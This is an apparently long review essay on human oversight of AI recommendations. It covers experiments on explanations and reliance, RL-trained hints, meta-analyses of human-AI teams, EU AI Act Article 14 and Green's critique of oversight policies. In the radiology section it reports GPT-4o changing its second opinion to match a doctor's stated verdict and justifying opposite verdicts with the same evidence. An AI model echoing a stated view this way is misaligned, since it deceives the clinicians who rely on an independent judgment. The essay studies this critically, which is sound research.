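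Whether that scepticism is useful depends on how often the model is right. If the rates stayed the same with a model that was right 90% of the time, people would judge 72.9% of its answers correctly with the trace and 66.2% with arguments on both sides. They would do better by accepting every answer, which would make them correct 90% of the time. The two-sided explanation would be better than the trace only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of a drug dose but probably not of a film recommendation.

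A published example of the two-sided text shows why it can make people doubt right answers. R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, but DeepSeek V3 still had to argue against the answer, so it listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half. An expert would see that R1 had made none of these mistakes, but a participant who couldn't do the integral might think it had.

After each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the supporting explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones and 56.5% of the traces. But V3 wrote the supporting explanations knowing only the problem and R1's answer, so they were the least likely to describe what R1 had done.

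Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful, but only 35.6% when they didn't. Their judgments were correct 55.8% of the time with helpful traces and 66.7% of the time with unhelpful ones. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may be a useful warning.

### Logic questions with a better result

Explanations helped much more in an experiment that Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong. One group of 20 students saw only the answers. The other three groups, also of 20, saw the answers with ChatGPT's explanations, with explanations by a human expert, or with the probability that ChatGPT assigned to each option. Students earned money for each correct answer.

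| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students recovered from an error if they rejected the wrong answer and chose the right one, which is harder than just rejecting the wrong one. Students therefore rejected wrong answers at least as often as the recovery rates show, and these rates are not comparable with the rejection rates for the science problems.

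ChatGPT's explanations raised both rates. Students who had them were 72.5% accurate, compared with 60% for ChatGPT alone. They were the only group to beat ChatGPT, and their lead over each of the other groups was statistically significant. Still, they left more than half of ChatGPT's errors uncorrected.

All the students saw the same ten questions, so the recovery rates depend on how ChatGPT explained four wrong answers. If one of those explanations contained an obvious mistake, it could account for much of the improvement. Cohen and colleagues also had no group that answered the LSAT questions without help, so it is unclear how many of the errors students would have avoided anyway. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, and at least one of them is probably a copying mistake.

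The result still differs sharply from the 2020 result for LSAT questions, even though the expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study. Perhaps ChatGPT-5's explanations of logic are better than the older ones. The comparison was also more favourable to explanations, because Bansal and colleagues compared them with a useful confidence score, whereas ChatGPT often gave a very high probability to a wrong option.

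### The same help with visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues also tested explanations on visual puzzles from a set called RAVEN, in which people work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options. Another 100 students solved ten puzzles each, and the AI was again right on six. Students without any help got 24.6% right, while the four groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an LLM's explanation, a heat map of influential areas or the probabilities made no significant difference compared with showing the answer alone.

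Students given the LLM's explanation accepted 84.2% of the right answers but recovered only 16.2% of the errors. Those given probabilities accepted 75.8% and recovered 37.5%. The difference in recovery across the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and the explanations and probabilities came from different models, which made different mistakes.

A smaller experiment with 27 students separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. The students first solved a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their choice each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation, even though their accuracy had not improved.

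Cohen and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference between the tasks. An LSAT question and its explanation are both text, so a reader can compare them line by line. With the puzzles, students had to translate sentences back into shapes and positions. The puzzle explanations may also have been worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote them, solved only 10 of 16 puzzles for the smaller experiment, and for some of them the researchers had to tell it the number of shapes.

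The models, questions and explanations all changed together, so the experiments can't show which reason matters most. The first reason also fits the science problems. Everything needed to check an LSAT argument is in the question, but checking a step in an integral requires mathematics that many participants didn't know.

### Sources and contradictions

People can also check an explanation against something outside it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants looked for sources, and they grew suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

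Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity so that they could independently vary whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Each participant saw all the combinations.

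Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as they had in 2020. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, and few other additions improved both rates. The increase for right answers was smaller with sources than with explanations.

Participants were more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question if they had seen an explanation, sources or both. A survey of user confidence would therefore not have shown the difference between explanations and sources.

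People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. This part of the experiment is weaker because Kim and colleagues used contradictions that had occurred naturally, in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, instead of inserting them at random. The questions behind those three may have differed from the rest in other ways.

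Contradictions may also help readers less as models improve, because a model that writes more coherently will produce fewer of them, even when its answer is wrong.

### Evidence on the same screen

A link helps people check an answer only if they open it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The sources may therefore have influenced participants partly by looking credible. Kim and colleagues had made sure the sources were good, but a model that cites a respectable page for a false claim might gain the same credibility.

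Warren and colleagues showed 208 participants eight claims each. Every claim came with a verdict of true or false from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, and a percentage for the model's certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. On the same screen, participants could click once to see two documents on which the model had based its verdict, without the publishers' names.

One group saw only this. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third also saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty. The uncertainty explanation used a method from Sun's thesis to point out where the documents and the claim agreed or conflicted. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The model labelled it false with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation said that the claim distorts a quotation from someone who had written that a windmill on a good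 site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation instead listed matching phrases, including "expended to" and "invested in building", which is accurate in a sense but hard to use.

Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research.

| Group | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts not used | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
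| No explanation | 72.8% | 64.5% | 83% |
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 60.5% | 57% |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 67.9% | 55% |

People with a verdict explanation used slightly more right verdicts and slightly more wrong ones, the familiar pattern, but the differences between groups in the use of verdicts were small and not statistically significant. All three groups did much better than chance at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones.

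Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people have access to evidence. This fits their results, but everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence made the difference. The decision was also easier than in the other experiments, because people could choose more research without having to name the right verdict or risk losing money on a wrong one.

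The result on how much participants read is more convincing. Only three of the 208 never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim, so people evidently do check when it takes one click. But they read less when given explanations, which is sensible if the explanations summarise the documents well but risky otherwise.

In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked testers to decide whether each claim was true. The testers mostly read the two short documents and ignored the AI, apparently because they had enough time and saw little need for its opinion. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict and added a time limit.

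With the publishers' names removed, participants looked for other signs of reliability, and several of them trusted documents more because they contained statistics. This was a weak check, since false statistics would presumably have reassured them just as well.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

The usual ways of training an LLM to write better explanations reward the model for correct answers or for text that people prefer. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried instead to reward good decisions by the reader, who had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post.

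The explanations were lists of hints from three leading LLMs about what to look for, such as run-on sentences or paragraphs of similar length. Shu and colleagues left out verdicts to avoid anchoring readers. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts, half written by people and half by GPT-5.4. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI posts.

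Shu and colleagues used these decisions to train a small model that predicts what people will decide after reading a given post and a given set of hints. It predicted 71.0% of individual decisions in a test, close to the 72.9% that they estimate is possible without knowing who is deciding. They then had Qwen 3.6, an open LLM, write eight sets of hints for each new post and gave each set the reward

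r = max(1 + log q, −5)

where q is the predicted probability that a person who reads the hints will decide correctly. If q is 0.9, the reward is about 0.9, and if q is 0.1, it is about −1.3. Training made Qwen more likely to write the kinds of hints that scored above the average of the eight.

For comparison, Shu and colleagues trained three other versions of Qwen. In the final experiment, 693 new participants made 7,455 decisions, each with hints from one of the four versions. The estimates below adjust for the difficulty of the posts and the skill of the participants.

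| What Qwen's training rewarded | People's accuracy | On human posts | On AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by people, as predicted from real decisions | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Correct decisions by people, as predicted from an LLM's imitation of them | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Correct verdicts by Qwen itself | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Hints that an LLM judge preferred | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

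Training on people's decisions beat training on a model's preferences by almost 13 percentage points. That model had mostly preferred hints about informality and other signs of a human writer, even for 83.6% of the AI posts. Its preferences may differ from people's, so the result doesn't show how well training on human preferences would have worked.

The LLM that imitated participants was also a poor substitute for them. It identified 76.4% of the posts correctly, far more than people did, so its decisions couldn't show which hints help someone who finds the task difficult.

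The final experiment had no group without hints, so it is unclear whether even the best version helped people more than no hints. The 51.3% figure comes from an earlier stage in which different models wrote the hints, so it is not a proper baseline.

A hint can also suggest an answer without stating it. One AI post contained the words "honestly I'm pumped but pretty nervous too". This sounds like a machine to someone told to look for neatly balanced emotional contrasts, but like a person to someone told to look for informal, emotive language. In the first stage, people recognised 65.3% of AI posts when the hints pointed to AI and 37.3% when they pointed to a human. The posts in the two groups also differed, but people seem to have followed the hints whether they pointed to AI or to a human.

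Training may therefore have made Qwen better at hinting at the right verdict without making people better at noticing when it was wrong. To find out, Shu and colleagues would have to report how often people decided correctly when the hints pointed to the wrong verdict. The version of Qwen that they rewarded for its own verdicts was right 85.7% of the time in a test, so anyone who only wants the correct answer would do better to use its verdict than the hints. People judging the fake hotel reviews also improved with a system's help, but the system did better alone.

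### What people need in order to catch an error

In the experiment with science problems, knowing the subject made a bigger difference than any explanation. Participants said whether they could solve each problem before seeing R1's answer. When they saw only the answer, without an explanation, they judged 80.0% of answers correctly on problems they said they could solve at once, compared with 47.4% on those they might solve with more time and 46.7% on those they couldn't solve.

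Some of that gap probably comes from easier problems. The participants who claimed to know a solution also had to give their own answer first, which may have kept R1's answer from swaying them. But an explanation alone seems unlikely to make up for a gap of more than 30 points.

Arguments for and against an answer helped most on problems that people might have solved with more time, where accuracy was 64.0% with both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for anyone who isn't confident of solving a problem. However, on problems that people couldn't solve, accuracy was slightly higher with the reasoning trace than with both sides (58.9% against 56.7%), and a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong. People probably need to know something about a subject to tell a serious objection from one that is only possible. These subgroups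 are small, and some of those for familiar problems may contain only about a dozen judgments.

Checkable evidence has the best support of the three, because Kim and colleagues' experiment was large and varied the sources independently of everything else. The LSAT results also support it, since students could check each step of an explanation against the question. Two-sided reasons look promising, but the only evidence is one small experiment and a pilot in which they lowered overall performance. Subject knowledge very probably helps, but researchers did not assign it at random.

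Evidence can also make people trust an LLM less without clearly changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an LLM's answer about scientific papers into individual claims, shows the evidence for each, and marks claims that the papers don't support. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit LLM-written text, and did a similar task with ordinary citations. They trusted the LLM significantly less with the detailed evidence, but didn't change significantly more of its text.

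The amount of editing is a rough measure, because correcting a false claim may take only one word. Participants also found the interface cluttered and felt short of time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that participants kept relying on the LLM's text to avoid a mentally tiring task.

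## What it takes for a person to make the final decision

The researchers who edited LLM-written text with PaperTrail could change any word, and the text became final only when they had finished. They had formal authority, which means that the person signs off on the result. A person has effective authority if judging the case differently would change the outcome.

A person with effective authority may still rarely disagree with the model. If a model is right 99% of the time, careful and careless officials will both approve nearly everything. To tell them apart, someone has to insert a few wrong recommendations and see who rejects them. A high rejection rate is also weak evidence of careful review, since an official could reject one case in ten at random.

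### From signing to deciding

Suppose a model wrongly recommends refusing somebody a disability benefit, and an officer has to approve or reverse the refusal. To put it right, she has to doubt the recommendation, work out the right answer and act on it:

chance of correction = P(doubts it) × P(finds the right answer, given doubt) × P(acts, given the right answer)

If these chances are 50%, 70% and 80% (all invented), she corrects 28% of the wrong refusals. If any one of the chances is close to zero, she corrects almost none of them, even if the other two are high.

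To doubt a model's recommendation, the person making the final decision first needs an independent view. She is more likely to have one if she reads the file before she sees the recommendation, which could anchor her. She also needs information that doesn't come from the model. If her screen shows only the model's summary, and the summary leaves out a letter from a hospital, she can't find the mistake however carefully she reads.

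Time and competence matter at the first two steps. In two minutes, she can read a summary but not a forty-page file, and the file won't help her if she can't follow the medical evidence. The last step depends on her freedom to reverse a refusal. If approving a refusal takes one click, while reversing it takes a written justification and counts against her monthly target, she may approve refusals that she believes are wrong.

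An officer who starts with all of this can lose some of it through habit. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose splitting the effect of an algorithm's advice into parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change when people first get advice. The habituation effect is the further change once they are used to it. The "skilling effect" is the difference between people who have just lost the advice and people who never had it.

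Suppose an officer without advice gets 80% of cases right. In her first week with the model she gets 86% right, but after a year of approving its recommendations she gets only 82% right. The immediate effect is +6 points, the habituation effect is −4 and the total is +2. If the system then breaks down and she gets 76% right by herself, the skilling effect is −4. A one-week trial would have measured only the immediate effect. Wang and Baiocchi's paper is about how to design trials, so it doesn't show how often people lose skills in this way. But of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

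### The same model in different roles

How much the person decides also depends on what they ask the model to do. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions people make with help from LLMs and found 17 roles for the model, which they arrange on a scale from human to AI control. The table shows what five of these roles would leave to a radiologist deciding whether a patient has a blood clot in the lung.

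| Role | What the model supplies | What the radiologist still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Communicator | A plain account of a verdict, for the patient | Reach the verdict and check that the account matches it |
| Explainer | Reasons for a verdict, its own or another system's | Check the reasons and look for evidence against them |
| Implicit reasoner | Points to consider, without a verdict | Weigh the points and decide |
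| Second opinion | A verdict to set beside the radiologist's | Reach a verdict first and settle any disagreement |
| Predictive model | A verdict | Accept or reject it |

The roles often overlap. Of the 113 papers, 48 gave the model at least two roles, most commonly making a prediction and then explaining it. A person who receives such an explanation is reviewing the model's prediction, even if the designers call the model an assistant. Withholding the prediction also has a drawback. Chappidi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to work out the answer from the model's hints disproportionately ignored its advice.

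The researchers then tested GPT-4o in several roles on 100 real radiology reports, changing only the prompt. Half the reports were from patients with a clot. The researchers left out reports that used words like "embolism", because those words usually revealed the answer. The model's accuracy ranged from 87% to 95%, depending on its role and on what the prompt said about somebody else's verdict. With 100 reports, some of that variation is noise.

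When asked for a second opinion, GPT-4o found a clot in six reports when told that the doctor had found one, and no clot in the same reports when told that the doctor had found none. A radiologist who wants an independent second opinion is therefore better off not telling the model what she thinks.

GPT-4o could use the same evidence to explain opposite verdicts from another system. When asked why the system had found a clot, it pointed to a small filling defect in an artery, "indicative of a pulmonary embolism". It cited the same defect when asked why the system had found no clot in the same patient, saying that the defect "may not meet the threshold". In other cases, it pointed out that the verdict looked wrong.

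This test shows that the role can change what a model writes, but it doesn't show how doctors would respond, because no radiologists took part. It also used GPT-4o, which is no longer a current model.

### Letting experts write the criteria

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) proposes a way to compare AI systems that write long answers to the same question. Experts decide what an answer must contain, and an LLM only checks whether each answer contains it.

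An expert first reads answers from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names. She highlights passages that matter or types notes about them. In Dietz's example, she highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and notes "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". Dietz calls such a piece of information a nugget. The expert marks each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid (a false claim, for example).

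The LLM helps only after that, by turning the expert's note into a question in a standard form. In this example, the question is how growing demand for avocados has contributed to crime and problems for law enforcement in Mexico. The expert can edit the question and preview which answers the LLM would match to it, with a quotation from each and a grade from 1 to 5. If no answer matches, the wording may be too narrow, and if all of them match, the nugget won't help separate the best systems from the rest.

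The LLM then checks every answer against every nugget and records its evidence, and a program combines the grades into scores. With 30 answers and 12 nuggets, the expert doesn't have to do any of the 360 checks. Afterward, she looks at the ranking and can change how much a category counts or see how a single nugget affects the scores.

Dietz compares this with two common arrangements. When an expert approves or corrects an LLM's scores, those scores can anchor her judgment, and the LLM may give higher scores to text that resembles its own writing. If she scores the answers without help, she avoids both problems but has to reduce a long text to one number. Experts get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go, and nobody else can tell from a 3 out of 5 what was wrong with the answer. A list of nuggets lets a colleague see which fact the expert wanted and dispute it.

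The expert does well here on the test of effective authority. She can change every system's scores by deleting a nugget or moving it from "should have" to "must have". She has less control over any particular answer, because the LLM decides whether "criminal groups are tied to avocado production" counts as a match. But whether something matches is a much narrower question than whether the answer is good, and a person can check the quotation in a few seconds.

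The method has weak points. An expert who finds nuggets by reading AI-written answers may overlook a fact that all the systems left out. The LLM's rewording can also change the meaning of the expert's note. In Dietz's example, the question mentions problems for law enforcement, which were in the highlighted sentence but not in the note. The expert also sees the rewording as a finished proposal, which reintroduces a little anchoring. Finally, an expert who is allowed to adjust the weights until the ranking matches her impression could simply reproduce that impression.

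Dietz built a working prototype and argues for the method from earlier research on anchoring, drifting standards and LLM judges, but reports no study of experts using the tool. A proper test would have one group of experts approve an LLM's scores, another score without help and a third write nuggets. Researchers could then compare the groups on time, agreement and how often they missed planted errors.

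### Fairness explanations in parole decisions

In Dietz's method, people set the criteria before the model applies them. Courts and agencies more often have a model make a recommendation about an individual before a person decides. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether people decide more fairly if they also see how biased the AI is.

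The researchers recruited 48 people in the United States with no special expertise, half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. Participants read profiles of parole candidates and chose to grant or deny parole. The researchers based the profiles on real criminal records but reassigned ethnicity and sex so that neither was related to reoffending. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a fairness explanation, in varying order. The explanation was a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased against an ethnic group and which features contributed to the bias.

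The study did not use a real AI. The researchers made the recommendations right exactly half the time and generated the charts from random numbers. This let them control what participants saw, but it also meant that the advice contained no information about whether a candidate would reoffend, so accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions.

Daish and colleagues measured bias by taking the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy on two groups of candidates, then averaging these gaps across participants. The average gap shrank a lot with the AI's recommendations and again with the explanations, and the researchers conclude that fairness explanations made decisions fairer.

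However, the number of decisions also doubled each time. With eight cases, a participant sees four Black and four white candidates. Being right about three of one group and two of the other makes a gap of 25 points, which can easily happen by luck. The last column below gives the average gap for an imaginary participant who has no bias and a 60% chance of being right about each candidate.

| Condition | Decisions | Gap by ethnicity (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap from luck alone (calculated) |
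|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| Recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| Recommendation and fairness explanation | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

Luck alone would produce the whole pattern. Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the experiment that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but this simple calculation suggests that they matter a great deal. Their other measures of fairness have the same problem, and some use even fewer decisions per group. The explanations may have helped, but the experiment gives no good evidence that they did.

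Daish and colleagues also report that participants' denials became more accurate. The share of denied candidates who had reoffended rose from 45.3% without AI to 62.8% with fairness explanations. The 45.3% is odd because half of all the candidates had reoffended, and people who are right about 60% of cases should normally be right about more than half of their denials. Perhaps some participants denied parole to almost none of their eight candidates, which would make this share very unstable.

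Participants were free to refuse the recommendations and often did, agreeing with 58.9% of them without the charts and 56.6% with the charts. That freedom wasn't enough for them to decide well, because they knew little about parole, had only a short profile to go on, and received recommendations no more accurate than a coin flip.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

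People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). But they did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This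 fits the idea that competence is a condition of effective authority.

Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Human-AI combinations did worse on decisions than on creating content, but only 34 results came from creative tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, points out that the 2022–23 studies taken alone showed no overall gain or loss.

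Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reply that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. A typical experiment had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with such feedback. When people received both explanations and feedback, the human–AI combination tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), but with explanations and no feedback it tended to do worse (g = −0.31).

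The reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The positive figure comes from 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect may be zero. No experiment varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, and Berger and colleagues say such experiments are still needed. Outside a laboratory, feedback may also be missing where it matters most. A parole board can find out whether the people it released reoffended, but not whether the people it kept in prison would have.

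The overall results are similar with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is encouraging for proposals like Dietz's, but such tasks may differ from the others in many ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

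### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires some of the conditions for effective authority when an AI system is high-risk. High-risk systems include many of those that employers use to screen applicants or agencies use to decide who gets essential services. The Act does not list labelling sentence pairs for research as a high-risk use.

Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The overseers must be in a position to do the following, as far as is appropriate:

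- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system

When certain systems identify a person from their face or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations using high-risk systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

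This covers competence and the freedom to refuse quite well. It covers time only indirectly, as part of "support", and Article 14 does not generally require overseers to form a view before they see the system's output. Awareness of automation bias also falls well short of protection from it. In the New York labelling experiment, knowing that the suggestions came from AI hardly helped.

The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the first group, stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration. A few days before that date, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed the start to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

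### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Canada, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition if important decisions receive "meaningful human review".

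Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do what the rules ask of them. He says the vast majority of research shows that people cannot dependably judge an algorithm's advice or correct its mistakes. His second objection is that, as a result, letting an agency use a doubtful algorithm as long as an official reviews its output makes the algorithm look safe without making it any better. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the official.

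He wants government agencies to justify each system in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. Some systems would be rejected whatever oversight the agency promised, for example because they violate basic rights. He doesn't want governments to ban algorithms altogether or to let them decide without human oversight.

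One answer to Green is that the evidence on human ability is more mixed than his first objection implies. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people improved on the AI when they were already better than it at the task, and an experienced judge or doctor may have knowledge that crowdworkers lack. Berger and colleagues would add that laboratory studies without feedback underestimate what people can learn. But an agency can rely on these points only if it can show that its own officials are competent and get feedback, which is the sort of evidence Green asks for.

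The AI Act requires risk management, accuracy testing and good data for high-risk systems, in addition to human oversight. It also mentions automation bias and requires that overseers have real authority, which makes it better than a rule that only requires a human signature. Still, a developer can provide an override button and a training course without finding out whether officials notice wrong recommendations. Planting known errors in a trial run could test this with little effort.

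Green's own proposal has drawbacks. Public approval takes time, and if an agency's past decisions were bad, delaying a better system would harm people too. A report written by an agency that wants to buy a system may also be as much of a formality as an official's signature.

### When the model is more accurate

There is a more basic case against giving people the last word. On a yes-or-no question, a person improves on a model only if they reject more wrong answers than right ones. With A and R again as the shares of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, and p as the model's accuracy, this means

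R / (1 − A) > p / (1 − p)

The person must be more than 4 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one if the model is right 80% of the time, and more than 19 times as likely if it is right 95% of the time.

An officer who rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and only 5% of right ones would do far better than most participants in the experiments on explanations. She would raise accuracy from 80% to 88% with the first model but lower it from 95% to about 93% with the second, even though she would catch most of the second model's errors. She has effective authority in both cases, but with the second model, claimants would get more correct decisions if she accepted every recommendation.

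If accuracy is all that matters and the measurement is sound, the model should decide such cases. Anyone who wants the officer to keep deciding them needs a reason other than accuracy, and should acknowledge the loss in accuracy.

A person who makes the final decision can be held accountable for it. A claimant can ask the officer who decided the claim for her reasons, and a court or a superior can hold the officer to them. But this is fair only if the officer had the time and information to decide otherwise. If she didn't, the people who bought the system and set her targets are responsible.

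Legitimacy is another reason to have a person decide. Some people think that when the state refuses someone's claim, it owes them a hearing with a person who can respond to their circumstances, and Green cites studies in which people found decisions by algorithms less fair and even dehumanising. Legitimacy doesn't necessarily require a person in every case. A claimant might be content with a quick automatic approval but want a human hearing after a refusal, especially if they have information the model never received.

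In many cases, the strongest reason for a person to make the final decision is that people disagree about what a correct decision is. Even if a model is 95% accurate at predicting who will be arrested again within two years, people still have to decide how much risk justifies keeping somebody in prison. Similarly, they have to decide which remarks count as hateful when careful readers disagree. A parole board could publicly set the acceptable level of risk and let a model apply it, much as Dietz's experts write criteria for an LLM. But the board would still need people to hear a prisoner's objection that the rule doesn't fit the case.
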